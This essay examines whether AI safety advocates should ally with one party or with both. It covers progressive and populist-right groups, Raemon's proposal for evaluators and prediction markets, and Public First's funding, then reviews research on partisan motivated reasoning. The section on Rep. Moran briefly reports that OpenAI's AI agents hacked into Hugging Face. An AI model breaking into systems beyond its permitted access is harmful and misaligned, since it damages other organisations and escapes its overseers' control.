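Rob Flaherty, a co-founder of the Democratic group Tomorrow Together, told the Associated Press that AI had been a "jump ball" at the start of the 2026 election cycle because voters didn't know which party to trust. Flaherty thinks Trump's opposition to regulation has since given Democrats the lead. The other co-founder, Karthik Ganapathy, said of Republicans, "I'd rather be us than them" (ABC News, *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda*, 2026).

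A party with such a lead has an electoral reason to keep AI in the news, write bills and discipline members who side with the industry. Its politicians don't all need to fear extinction, or even think about it much, as long as they believe strict rules win votes. Neutral advocates can offer politicians good arguments, but they have a harder time offering one party an advantage over the other.

Three groups act on something like this theory. In *The AI factions* (2026), Kate Gage of the Higher Ground Institute calls them "AI Populists" and separates them from the AI safety faction. The populists think the main problem is who controls AI, while the safety faction thinks advanced AI itself could be catastrophic and that both parties must treat the issue as their own. Gage traces the populists' money to tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic Party donors.

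Tomorrow Together is the most openly partisan of the three. Flaherty worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign. The group spent $6.5 million in the midterms supporting candidates who wanted more regulation, and pushed for limits on AI and data centers. In November 2026, it announced a research project on how Democrats should talk to voters about AI, with an initial budget of $1.1 million. Its chief program officer, Maddie Kriger, told the AP that getting this right would be "critical to winning people's votes". She also thought worse AI incidents were possible within a year, and wanted the group to be ready to help people and act if they happened.

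Guardrails Alliance is a super PAC that the Democratic operatives Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix launched in June 2026. It had about $5 million from tech employees, unions and parents, and hoped to raise $15 million for the election, according to *Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026). Gage lists the American Federation of Teachers, the American Association of University Professors and employees of AI companies among its donors. Its main opponent, Leading the Future, has raised more than $140 million. Because Guardrails Alliance cannot hope to match the industry's spending, it aims to make AI industry money "politically toxic", so that candidates are afraid to accept the industry's help.

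In October, Guardrails Alliance announced that it would spend $1.2 million against three House candidates whom Leading the Future had backed. Two were Republicans, Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona. The third was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California whose opponent was a democratic socialist. The group is therefore not quite aligned with the Democratic Party. It belongs to a movement against the industry that works mostly through Democrats but will punish some of them.

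Other progressives want the whole party to adopt the same policy. Representative Greg Casar, the co-author of the superintelligence ban, urged all Democrats to refuse the industry's money. He told Common Dreams that progressives' effort to make a leading AI super PAC "as toxic as AIPAC", the pro-Israel lobby, was having an effect (*'Stand With the People'*, 2026). In a letter, Guardrails Action threatened "active, mobilized opposition" to politicians who would not commit to safety regulations (Gold, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*, 2026).

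Bores founded the nonprofit Who Decides in September 2026 with Anna Myers, his former chief of staff, after losing a congressional primary in which Leading the Future had spent more than $7.6 million against him. Who Decides had raised $10 million by its launch and wanted to raise another $20 million in 2027. The group, which does not spend money on candidates, plans to work in 11 battleground states through organizations that Democrats already trust. It plans to help each organization develop its own agenda and help them all agree on a minimum set of demands. Bores had some practice at this from the RAISE Act, which needed a coalition of 55 organizations with interests ranging from AI policy to chatbots in schools.

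Bores told Gioino that Who Decides is open to anyone, but every politician who had contacted him by mid-September was a Democrat. They included seven major presidential candidates, which is a lot of access for a new group.

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, and Trahan, writing as a member, argues that they should start writing rules now. She says the risks are too urgent to leave until after the 2028 election, and the next president will inherit whatever Congress puts in place. For two years, she writes, supporters of AI safety in Washington had mostly been on the defensive, stopping bans on state laws and protecting state bills from weakening amendments. She also rejects the argument that rules would give China the lead, pointing out that California's law on advanced AI took effect in January and the state is still home to many of the top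 companies. One state's law, in effect for less than a year, is weak evidence for her view, but it does count against predictions that companies would leave immediately.

Her proposals combine the concerns of both factions. She wants Congress to decide who is responsible when an AI agent hurts someone, and says voters want to know whether their jobs will exist in five years. But she would begin with catastrophic risk, by strengthening the FRONTIER Act. Independent evaluators would work inside the largest AI companies, developers would have to report near misses, and the government could pause a model if its developer failed to reduce a catastrophic risk.

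Trahan introduced the original FRONTIER Act with a Republican, Jay Obernolte, and describes an "emerging bipartisan consensus" on catastrophic risk. She argues for Democrats to lead on the issue more than to claim it as their own, since they will need Republican support to pass laws at least until 2029. A bill without 60 Senate votes can still fail there, and Trump can veto one that passes. A Democratic majority can do more on its own to stop bad bills, because a ban on state AI laws couldn't pass Congress without some Democratic votes.

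### The populist right

Conservatives can make a parallel case for an alliance with the right. In September 2025, Geoffrey Miller, a University of New Mexico psychologist who has long followed AI risk, called on the audience at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington to treat developers of superintelligence as "traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith". Later that day he confronted Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, and argued that the AI industry "shares virtually no ideological overlap with national conservatism", according to a news report excerpted in *maga speakers at natcon were mostly against ai*.

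Miller told the conference that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but spent most of the talk on the harm it would do if it didn't. He said AI tutors would teach children the secular, left-wing values of the San Francisco Bay Area. He predicted that machines would take every job, leaving husbands unable to support their families and everyone dependent on welfare. AI companions would put people off marriage, he said, and engineers without religion would come to worship their own creation. He also compared AI systems to immigrants who would take jobs and never assimilate. He wanted a worldwide shutdown of superintelligence research, backed by treaties, and said that racing China to build it was like racing off a cliff.

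This policy is much stricter than Trahan's, and Miller reached it from premises that most Democrats reject. He also chose his audience with some care. About 1,200 people had registered for the conference, including many Trump administration staffers, and Republicans then controlled the presidency and both chambers of Congress. A Democratic ally could not have delivered the same message there.

When Miller posted the talk on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader welcomed the outreach but asked whether he really opposed atheism and genetic engineering. If not, the reader thought, it was "a bit disrespectful and manipulative" to speak as though he did. Miller answered that he had been an atheist for decades and was now agnostic, and that he had no objection to modest genetic selection. But he thought that contempt for religion had kept AI safety advocates from reaching religious people, and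 that some people who wanted to redesign humanity had come to welcome its replacement by machines. By this account, the talk was more sincere than the reader feared, though the audience might have wanted to know that he was agnostic.

The populist right may also be too weak to shape policy. One LessWrong member called this faction "flashy" but unable to set Republican policy over the opposition of the party's pro-technology wing, and expected it to matter only as a tie-breaker when Democrats and other Republicans disagreed. Gage found that it had no super PAC money in the 2026 midterms and had influence mainly through voters who turned against data centers. It does include some prominent politicians, such as Florida governor Ron DeSantis, who has distanced himself from Trump's support for the AI industry. Populists on the left and right already oppose the same companies over data centers,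 so a movement against the industry might cross party lines even if its members agree on little else.

### Allies with other priorities

The most serious objection to all these alliances is that the ally may have a different goal. Suppose the government took over the leading AI companies, shared their profits with displaced workers and banned their political donations. That might satisfy someone who worries mainly about who controls AI, but anyone who worries that nobody will be able to control it would still object if the government kept building the same systems.

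In the asteroid essay's comments, the reader who favored the left cited two left-wing writers, Mike Monteiro and Sam Kriss, as proof that the left takes extinction seriously. Another reader replied that both were mostly complaining about cultural decline and mentioned extinction only for effect. The first reader's better answer was that the left would contain more people worried about extinction if AI safety advocates joined it. This is plausible, since new members can change a party's priorities, but a few thousand specialists would compete with unions, teachers and opponents of data centers, who have many more votes.

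Leicht expects any popular movement to drop extinction from its agenda. McCoy replies that jobs, surveillance and data centers are "symptoms" of a problem that AI safety advocates also want to fix, which is that investors and executives answer to nobody. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction, says advocates must "take side roads to get to the destination". On this view, they have little to lose, because extinction ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in a 2025 poll cited by Transformer. A coalition might get the risk of extinction addressed in a bill that would otherwise ignore it.

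Some political demands would do more than others to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. A rule that lets independent evaluators into AI companies would help with both ordinary and catastrophic harms. A ban on a data center near a school might only move the computers to another county. Advocates could therefore join a coalition for particular bills and check whether each one reduces the risk they care about, without promising to support everything their allies want.

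The ownership argument also has an internal conflict, because a party that gains votes from being the only one to favor regulation may prefer a good campaign issue to a compromise that lets the other party share the credit. Gun control is a discouraging precedent. Democrats have campaigned on it for decades, and Gioino notes that background checks have close to 90 percent support in both parties, yet Congress rarely acts. Owning a popular issue therefore doesn't guarantee a law. Supporters of taking a side can answer that Republicans might have done even less without the pressure, and that groups willing to oppose Democrats such as Gomez can stop the party from taking their support for granted.

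Allies can also change what advocates believe. In the 2012 LessWrong thread, one member imagined living among citizens who wondered whether a flight of birds meant that Jupiter no longer wanted heretics thrown to the lions. A strict reasoner would point out that birds are poor evidence about Jupiter, but someone who wanted to save the heretics would say that eagles carry the most urgent omens. Another member accepted that people doing politics shouldn't antagonize their allies, but feared that they would come to believe the false claims they had defended insincerely.

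## The case for working with both parties under safeguards for honest thinking

Some advocates want allies in both parties, even though they accept that political allies can distort their beliefs. They would set up checks to catch anyone, including themselves, who stops reasoning well.

### Politics as "hard mode"

*Politics is hard mode*, which Rob Bensinger posted on LessWrong in July 2014, is an early statement of this view. Bensinger preferred "hard mode" to "mind-killer" because difficulty comes in degrees and depends on the person. Calling politics hard may also prompt people to ask what would make it easier, when being told that it kills minds might just make them leave. He also thought that calling someone "mindkilled" sounds like calling them stupid, and that people more readily admit to struggling with a challenge than to having a defect.

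Bensinger was responding to Miri Mogilevsky, who had objected to the word "individually" in the 2007 essay. If people may discuss politics only with others who are already rational, they can't discuss it with anyone, since nobody is fully rational. Mogilevsky thought people trying to reason better should help one another with politics instead. Avoiding politics wouldn't protect them from taking sides. Psychologists had recently split into camps over failed attempts to replicate well-known studies, with accusations of bullying and witch-hunts, although no political party had a stake in the results.

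Yudkowsky replied that "national politics as seen on TV" would often have been closer to what he meant. He mentioned Robin Hanson's advice to tug the rope sideways. One more person on either side of a huge tug-of-war changes very little, but a sideways pull may move the rope because nobody is resisting it. A bill on reporting AI accidents, with sponsors from both parties, is more like a sideways pull than a televised fight over abortion, so Yudkowsky's clarification leaves more room for it than the slogan seemed to.

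Bensinger wasn't trying to get more people to talk about politics, but one commenter expected the new phrase to do that, because people naturally respond to hard mode with "Bring it on!" Political arguments were already tempting enough. On the commenter's own blog, posts tagged as controversial political rants had a median of about 16,000 views in 2014, roughly five times as many as posts about rationality.

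The commenter also pointed out that players who lose a game and drivers who hit a tree know they have failed, but people who reason badly about politics can go their whole lives thinking that everyone else is wrong. Calling politics hard doesn't solve this problem. Advocates who take up politics need someone else to tell them when they have gone wrong, and political alliances tend to discourage that.

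### Why allies stop reporting faults

Raemon's *A high integrity/epistemics political coalition?* (2025) proposes a way to get honest feedback inside an alliance. Raemon, who works on the team that runs LessWrong, wants a political bloc strong enough to stop the development of dangerously powerful AI but still with good epistemics, meaning habits that lead to accurate beliefs.

His proposal grew out of two donations. In 2022 he gave money to Carrick Flynn, a congressional candidate from the effective altruism movement, and felt "kinda skeezy" about it, because the main argument he had heard for Flynn was that Flynn belonged to the movement. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had made money plentiful, and Raemon heard people say that anyone could get some by claiming to care about the right causes. He later gave $7,000 to Alex Bores with more confidence, because Bores had already passed an AI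 safety bill.

Raemon worries that a bloc could win power and still fail. It might create an agency that mostly hands out favors, or put in charge trusted experts who are wrong about which AI systems are dangerous. A rule that works at first might be useless twenty years later. The bloc might also win a law that sounds right but solves a different problem. He cites environmentalists who got nuclear power banned and made things worse.

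The main obstacle is what Raemon calls "mutual reputation alliances", in which people recommend one another and keep quiet about one another's faults. This can mislead donors even if nobody lies. Suppose a fundraiser learns that a candidate broke a promise to a colleague. Reporting it would annoy the candidate and everyone who had vouched for them, including people whose recommendations the fundraiser will need next year. The fundraiser says nothing, so donors can't tell whether the candidate has a clean record or people are keeping quiet. Raemon expects the pressure to keep quiet to spread from politicians to their fundraisers, and from there to the community where those fundraisers discuss ideas.

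The information donors most need is also private. They want to know whether a candidate will keep a promise once breaking it becomes useful, and the people best placed to judge have worked closely with the candidate. These people often belong to the same alliance, and will talk only if nobody can trace what they say back to them. Some are loyal, but others are afraid, because powerful people can damage a critic's career or sue for libel.

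Donors can't judge a candidate's sincerity by public statements alone, because anyone can say "I believe in AI safety". A statement helps only if an insincere candidate would find it harder to make than a sincere one. Raemon suggests looking for a series of public commitments that would be embarrassing to break. For an organization, he would look for rules that make it hard for the leaders to abandon its principles. He thinks OpenAI's nonprofit structure at least delayed such a betrayal by several years.

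One reader doubted that politicians suffer much for breaking promises. Britain's Liberal Democrats are a partial counterexample. They pledged in 2010 to oppose higher tuition fees, joined a government that tripled them, and fell from 57 seats to 8 at the next election. Voters had other reasons to be angry with that government, though. Raemon replied to the reader that few politicians will go on record saying that AI threatens human survival, so one who does takes at least some risk.

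### Evaluators, reviews and bets

Raemon's main safeguard is independent evaluators, whom he calls watchdogs. Campaigns often raise their first money quietly so that rivals can't interfere. During that period, the evaluators would investigate candidates and share their findings privately with donors. Afterward they would publish their reviews, so that outsiders could check their judgment and see whether the bloc was getting worse.

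He wants the reviews to separate observations from inferences, and one cause from another. This would be especially useful in a bloc with members from both parties. A conservative donor could accept an evaluator's account of how a senator voted while ignoring the evaluator's opinion of the senator's character.

The evaluators should not also be fundraisers. Raemon thinks that persuading hundreds of people to donate often requires a state of mind that makes careful judgment harder, and that few people are good at both. He also wants evaluators to work as individuals, because people in an organization share its reputation and feel pressure not to embarrass each other. For this reason, he dropped his initial comparison of the idea to GiveWell, which evaluates charities.

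Reviews published after an election can't recover money donors have already spent. They help only if the same donors keep giving, remember which evaluators were wrong, and are willing to act on a warning. That last condition is why Raemon says donors share responsibility for not being exploited.

His last safeguard is a prediction market, in which people trade contracts that pay out if a given event happens. For example, a contract might pay $1 if a candidate breaks a promise within five years. If it trades at 30 cents, traders collectively think there is about a 30 percent chance that the candidate will break it. Raemon hopes evaluators who forecast well in public would earn trust for private judgments whose evidence they can't share.

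Somebody would still have to decide whether the candidate had broken the promise. Some of Raemon's sample contracts depend on one person's opinion, such as "I will think [Candidate X] betrayed a campaign promise". A candidate who loses never gets the chance to keep most promises, so the market would have to cancel those bets. Raemon also admits he doesn't know how libel law would treat a public market on someone's integrity.

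The proposal was mostly untried in December 2025. Raemon knew of several rounds of coordinated giving, in which organizers reached large numbers of donors through shared documents and direct messages. He thought these networks were good at raising money and wanted them to add safeguards. LessWrong has a modest version of one such safeguard. Raemon says that members may argue about whether a candidate would do good or harm, but that the site keeps posts meant to rally support off its front page. This separates evaluation from campaigning, but on a forum where nobody is deciding how to spend millions of dollars.

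### Rating one legislator

Raemon sorts the evidence about a candidate into three tiers. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is a useful test case for them because he has done a lot on AI even though his party's leader opposes regulation. Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, calls him arguably the most proactive House Republican on AI safety and transparency.

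At the end of June 2026, Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act. It would require companies that build the most advanced models to tell the Commerce Department when a model shows a dangerous capability, when someone breaches its security or when a safety incident occurs, according to Moran's press release, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. About a month later, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. Irwin reports that Moran's was the only bill that would have forced OpenAI to disclose the attack.

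Moran then co-sponsored the Kill Switch Act, which would require leading AI companies to keep the ability to shut down or slow their models. The bill would also let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.

| Tier | Raemon's test | Moran's record |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Has made a politically costly decision on principle | Unclear |
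| Top | Has no record of sociopathic behavior | Public sources can't settle this |
| Top | Has passed a bill that would reduce the risk | None by October 2026 |
| Middle | Has said publicly that he wants to pass such a bill | Yes, and has introduced one |
| Middle | Consistently makes sense | Essays and bills on closely related risks since October 2025 |
| Minimum | Makes sense in private, ideally with a reliable person to vouch for him | AI policy advocates call him willing to think independently |
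| Minimum | Is qualified for the office | Has served in the House since 2023 |

Moran clearly reaches the middle tier. It is harder to judge whether he has done anything that could hurt him politically. Most Republican politicians avoid discussing the risks of an industry so close to Trump, so Moran may be taking a chance by discussing them. But Trump endorsed him, and Moran denies that he is nudging his party toward a stronger position. Donors would learn much more if Trump attacked one of Moran's bills and Moran kept fighting for it.

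Judging legislators by whether they have passed a bill also favors some of them for reasons unrelated to integrity. Raemon credits Bores and Scott Wiener, a California state senator, for legislation, but both are Democrats who served in legislatures their own party controlled. Moran works in a Congress that rarely passes AI bills, and he doesn't sit on the committees most relevant to them. His party will also be in the House minority from January 2027, because Democrats won the chamber in the November 2026 midterms. A bloc that ranked candidates by the laws they had passed might unintentionally give mostly to Democrats. It could correct for this by comparing each candidate with colleagues in the same chamber.

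### One network with two committees

The Public First network tries to solve a different problem: how one group can campaign in both parties. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, launched it in late 2025 to counter the industry's super PAC, Leading the Future. Its central organization, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) group that works alongside two super PACs. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans.

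The separate committees make sense because many congressional districts are so safe for one party that its primary decides who wins. A Republican candidate in such a district may not want help from a group that also pays for Democrats' ads. A Republican committee can hire people whom Republican voters trust and speak to those voters' concerns, and the Democratic committee can do the same with Democratic voters.

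In July 2026, Public First Action also announced a $15 million project to increase support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*.

This structure addresses the claim about audiences, because neither party's voters have to hear the other's slogans. It does much less to address the claim about thinking, because each committee has a reason to keep quiet about the faults of the candidates it supports, and both depend on the same network. Public First has the role Raemon gives to fundraisers, so a donor who took his advice would still want evaluators outside Public First.

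### Arguments written for conservatives

Most people in AI safety are poorly placed to write for Republicans. In a survey by AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, fewer than 2 percent of the effective altruists and alignment researchers surveyed identified as conservative. AE Studio's *Making a conservative case for alignment* (2024), posted shortly after Trump's election victory, describes how the company's staff had been trying to persuade Republican lawmakers.

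They argued that preventing AI from disempowering humanity is conservative "in the most fundamental sense", because conservatives want to preserve what civilization has built. They also appealed to national strength, arguing that an AI nobody could control would threaten American sovereignty as much as a Chinese one would, so the United States had to lead in both capability and safety. They proposed a research effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project and said a conservative approach didn't require slowing progress.

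That last point depends on finding safety methods that also make AI more capable. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for what developers give up, in money or performance, to make a system safer. AE Studio hoped for a negative tax and expected the incoming Republican government to reject anything that significantly raised costs or reduced performance. If most useful safety measures do slow companies down, this pitch won't work for those measures.

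Others have addressed the same audience. In testimony to a House committee, Beall (2025) said the United States was in two races with China, one for commercial dominance and another, which got less attention, toward superintelligence. Townhall's *Why conservatives must lead on securing AI* (2025) told conservatives they had a responsibility to act while they held power, and named Josh Hawley, Steve Bannon and Tucker Carlson among those who had already joined the cause.

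Rep. Nathaniel Moran's own writing needs less translation. His 2026 Newsweek essay, available on his office's website, opens with Alan Turing's 1951 warning that people should "expect the machines to take control". *Open the pod bay doors, Congress*, his October 2025 essay in The Hill, opens with AI systems that increasingly do the work of technical staff at AI companies. Neither opening depends on conservative values, and an alignment researcher could have written either one. Both essays were for general readers, though, and a speech to Republican primary voters might need to be different.

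### Is tailoring honest?

An advocate can choose different true arguments for different listeners without deceiving anyone. A reasonable test is whether the advocate believes each argument and would repeat it to the other audience. Someone who wants a worldwide halt to superintelligence research would fail this test by telling a Republican senator that safety requires no slowdown. AE Studio's staff seem to pass, because they made the same argument on LessWrong, where many readers disagreed with it. They also asked for "genuine conservatives" to do this work and warned against "feigning allegiance".

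They also had a financial interest, because AE Studio does the kind of research they urged lawmakers to fund, as they admitted in a footnote. They said they had been reluctant to advocate for it until others encouraged them to be more direct. The admission is to their credit, but the lawmakers needed to know about the financial interest more than readers of LessWrong did.

Being honest with one party can still offend the other. The same post compares Trump favorably with Kamala Harris, whose remarks on AI risk it calls "DEI-flavored", a reference to diversity programs that many conservatives oppose. Yudkowsky advised against this kind of jab. A movement with a different message for each party has to assume that both parties will read both messages.

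Some tailored arguments also encourage the kind of reasoning that worried Yudkowsky. Townhall's list of supporters gives conservatives a party cue by showing that people on their side already agree. The list may be accurate and persuasive, but readers who support AI safety because Tucker Carlson does may stop if he changes his mind.

### Can anyone predict the effect?

AE Studio's evidence that the approach worked came from its own meetings. Its staff said that when they explained how little anyone understands the inner workings of AI models, and how steadily the models improve, Republican policymakers had "oh shit, this seems like a big deal" moments and began to propose solutions themselves. Nobody compared these meetings with similar ones that used a different argument, so it is hard to know whether the conservative framing mattered or the technical explanation alone would have been enough.

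Some of the post's predictions look less accurate now. It described Trump as probably sympathetic to the basic concern, but he has since called AI takeover a hoax. It also predicted that Republicans would reject costly safety measures, which describes the White House better than Moran, whose bills would impose new duties on AI companies.

The effect of the argument about China is especially hard to predict. A senator who hears about Beall's two races could decide to seek an agreement on superintelligence or try to win both races. One commenter on the post wrote a dialogue comparing the AI race to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Persuading one driver that the race matters may just make that driver go faster. Another commenter was more hopeful, recalling that President Ronald Reagan negotiated arms control agreements with the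 Soviet Union.

Many Republicans have also reached similar positions for their own reasons. Texas state senator Angela Paxton told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that she objected to the proposed ban on state AI laws because it would have undone a Texas law protecting children. Hawley's *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (2026) begins with a crowded town meeting in Festus, Missouri, and combines safety with jobs and data centers. Advocates may do better to look for Republicans with reasons like these than to guess which new argument will persuade the rest. But such an alliance holds only where the reasons overlap. Paxton's concern for the Texas law, for example, gives her no obvious reason to support federal rules against AI takeover.

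### When an AI company pays

Public First has a conflict of interest that separate committees can't fix. Anthropic, one of the companies that any serious AI safety law would regulate, gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. Without money on that scale, the network could hardly compete with Leading the Future. But even if Anthropic's leaders sincerely want regulation, they may prefer the rules that suit the company best.

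Spending on both parties doesn't prove that a group is neutral, since Leading the Future has also backed Republicans and Democrats. Each party also has a different reason to be suspicious of Anthropic's money. Republicans may distrust a company that the Pentagon called "woke", and Casar wants Democrats to refuse all AI industry money.

A donor that size can influence a group without giving instructions, because the group will hope for another donation. Raemon's account of reputation alliances applies here as much as to candidates. In October 2026, Shakeel Hashim wrote in Transformer that a leaked AI bill from Anthropic was weak and undermined the company's "safety first" approach. Public First could show its independence by opposing a weak bill from its own donor, or by backing a stricter one that Anthropic disliked. Either choice would be far more convincing than a statement that the network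 is bipartisan, because it could cost Public First millions of dollars.

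## Does partisanship make people reason badly?

Advocates who would keep AI safety out of party politics and those who would build safeguards into a political alliance both believe that taking sides makes people judge evidence worse. Psychologists and political scientists have tested this claim in dozens of experiments and found some bias in most of them. The bias is usually smaller than the word "mind-killer" suggests, and researchers still disagree about how much of it comes from party loyalty.

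### Rating arguments

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, tested how people treat arguments they already agree or disagree with. Their two experiments involved 126 and 136 students from introductory political science courses at Stony Brook University in New York. The students gave their views on gun control or affirmative action, then rated eight arguments on the issue, four on each side, from 0 to 100. Taber and Lodge took the arguments from parties and campaign groups, such as the National Rifle Association (NRA), and edited them to be about equally long and complex. They told the students to set their feelings aside and to expect to explain the controversy to other students.

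The students still thought their own side had the better arguments. Taber and Lodge scored each student's prior position from 0 (firmly against) to 1 (firmly in favor), and scored the student's overall verdict on the eight arguments the same way. The verdicts of students firmly against and students firmly in favor differed by 0.33 to 0.47, depending on the issue and the experiment. The computer also secretly timed their reading. Students spent a second or two longer on arguments they disagreed with, and those who knew a lot about politics or felt strongly spent 25 to 50 percent longer. When asked to list their thoughts in the second experiment, students had more to say about the arguments they disagreed with, and almost all of it was critical.

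In another task, the students could open eight of sixteen hidden arguments, each labeled with its source. The most politically knowledgeable third chose their own side's sources 70 to 75 percent of the time. A typical knowledgeable opponent of gun control opened six arguments from the NRA or the Republican Party and two from the other side.

Some students also ended up with more extreme views, although they had read equal numbers of arguments from each side. Among the most knowledgeable students who rated arguments about affirmative action, views became 27 percent more extreme on average. Students who had rated the arguments evenly did not shift this way. This finding is the least secure, because each of these groups had only about 40 students and earlier psychologists who measured attitudes directly had mostly failed to find such a shift.

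Taber and Lodge seriously considered that the students might be behaving sensibly. Someone who has thought hard about gun control has some reason to trust their own conclusion over a paragraph from a lobby group, so "skepticism" might be a fairer word than "bias". But Taber and Lodge saw nothing rational in avoiding the other side's arguments. An AI safety advocate who finds flaws in every industry study could make the same defense, and might be right, but only if they read the studies.

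### Skin cream and gun control

Nobody can say exactly how strong an argument is, so it is hard to prove that someone has rated one wrongly. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, avoided this problem by using a puzzle with one right answer, which they gave to 1,111 American adults in 2013. Some of them read about a trial of a new cream for skin rashes and saw a table of results. They had to decide whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than people who didn't. The table below shows the original numbers, which Yu and Opfer (2024) later reused in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*. Participants saw the counts but not the percentages in the last column.

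| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 74.8% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 83.6% |

Two easy mistakes make the cream seem to work. The first is to look only at the people who used it, of whom 223 got better and 75 got worse. Rashes often heal on their own, so those numbers mean little without the results for untreated people. The second is to compare the 223 with the 107 who got better without the cream, which ignores that more than twice as many people used the cream as didn't.

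The right method is to compare the share of people who got better in each group. About 75 percent of those who used the cream got better (223 out of 298), compared with about 84 percent of those who didn't (107 out of 128), so the people who used the cream did worse. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer. Across the whole experiment, 59 percent of participants got it wrong, more than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

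Other participants saw the same numbers with different labels. The rows were cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns and cities that hadn't, and the columns were cities where crime fell and cities where it rose. Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings for some participants, so the right answer was that bans went with less crime in one version and more crime in the other.

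Liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans did about equally well when the table was about skin cream, but not when it was about guns. Among people who scored high on a test of numeracy (skill with numbers), those whose politics matched the right answer were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics matched the wrong one. Among low scorers, the gap was 25 points. Politics therefore seemed to divide people who were good with numbers more than people who weren't. The 20-point difference between the two gaps is a rough estimate, though, with a margin of error of 16 points.

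Kahan and colleagues' explanation is that people who are good with numbers do the arithmetic only when the shortcut gives an answer they dislike. For example, if the shortcut suggests that the ban increased crime, a numerate Democrat who supports gun control looks again, does the division and finds that crime was more likely to fall in cities with a ban. If the shortcut suggests that the ban reduced crime, she is satisfied and stops, so she gets the answer wrong. A Democrat who is bad with numbers is likely to get it wrong in both cases.

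Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024) point out in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* that this explanation involves a motive to reason but no motivated reasoning. Politics affects whether the Democrat who is good with numbers does the division, but she doesn't twist the evidence once she has done it. If that is how the bias works, an advocacy group could reduce it by requiring staff to check the statistics they like as carefully as the ones they don't.

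Kahan and colleagues don't consider the behavior stupid, because one person's opinion about gun control has almost no effect on crime, but that person can lose friends or even work for holding an opinion their peers reject. They also think very few facts carry this social penalty. For example, Americans don't split along party lines over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, even though governments regulate medicines. If Kahan and colleagues are right, advocates can ask legislatures for AI laws without damaging anyone's judgment, as long as answers to factual questions about AI don't become signs of which side people are on.

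### Does ability make the bias worse?

The numeracy result became famous, but other researchers have had trouble reproducing it. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre quote the journalist Ezra Klein's summary: "The smarter the person is, the dumber politics can make them." If true, this would be bad news for AI safety, a field full of people who are good at mathematics.

In *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), Persson, Andersson and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 3,000 people. They registered their analysis in advance, so they couldn't choose a favorable one after seeing the data. Yu and Opfer report that the replication found no general tendency for numeracy to widen the political gap, but others describe its results as mixed.

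Kahan and Peters had blamed earlier failed replications on small, unrepresentative samples. To address this criticism, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the American population. One of the original researchers had confirmed beforehand that the panel was good enough. Each participant got a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

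People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. This bias was clear, but numeracy didn't increase it, since more numerate people were more accurate by about the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the original topic, the bias was about 19 points among the less numerate half and about 2 points among the more numerate half. This is the opposite of what Kahan and colleagues found, although the difference could have been due to chance.

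Tests in other countries also found a bias, but ability had no consistent effect on it. Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow*, gave about 1,200 Swedes similar tables about refugees and crime, and about gender quotas and company profits. People were 13 or 14 points less likely to read a table correctly when the result went against their values. Numeracy reduced the bias on refugees but increased it on quotas. The researchers also gave some participants only 45 seconds per table, because they thought hurried people might rely more on their feelings, but the time limit made no difference to the bias.

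Yu and Opfer may have found part of the explanation. Among the 1,000 American adults they tested online, numeracy magnified the effect of what people already believed about the particular question, but not the effect of their politics. Numeracy helped people more when the data agreed with their beliefs. This also happened with a question about a made-up skin cream, because many participants had an opinion about whether it would work. Yu and Opfer hadn't planned this analysis, so it needs repeating, but it suggests that the effect isn't specific to politics. In a preregistered British study from November 2025, listed in NOMIS Foundation's *Publications in Cognitive control by NOMIS researchers*, 504 participants rated news messages and showed motivated reasoning on non-political topics as well as political ones.

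Making the evidence easier to read seems to help. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, gave participants a table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns affected support for extremism. In their first experiment, with 974 people in Britain, they explained how to do the calculation, which reduced the bias only slightly. In their second, they printed the percentages next to the counts, and the bias shrank substantially. Many people apparently rely on their beliefs when a table is too much work to interpret, but accept an unwelcome answer when the table shows it directly.

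The evidence still supports a weaker idea, that ability doesn't protect people from bias. In the American test by Stagnaro and colleagues, numerate people were more accurate overall, but politics affected them just as much. Some evidence also suggests that knowledge and skill help people defend beliefs they already hold. Taber and Lodge found this with political knowledge, and Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021) found it across three studies in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*. Tappin and colleagues separated people's political identity from their beliefs about the facts, and found that ability magnified only the effect of the beliefs.

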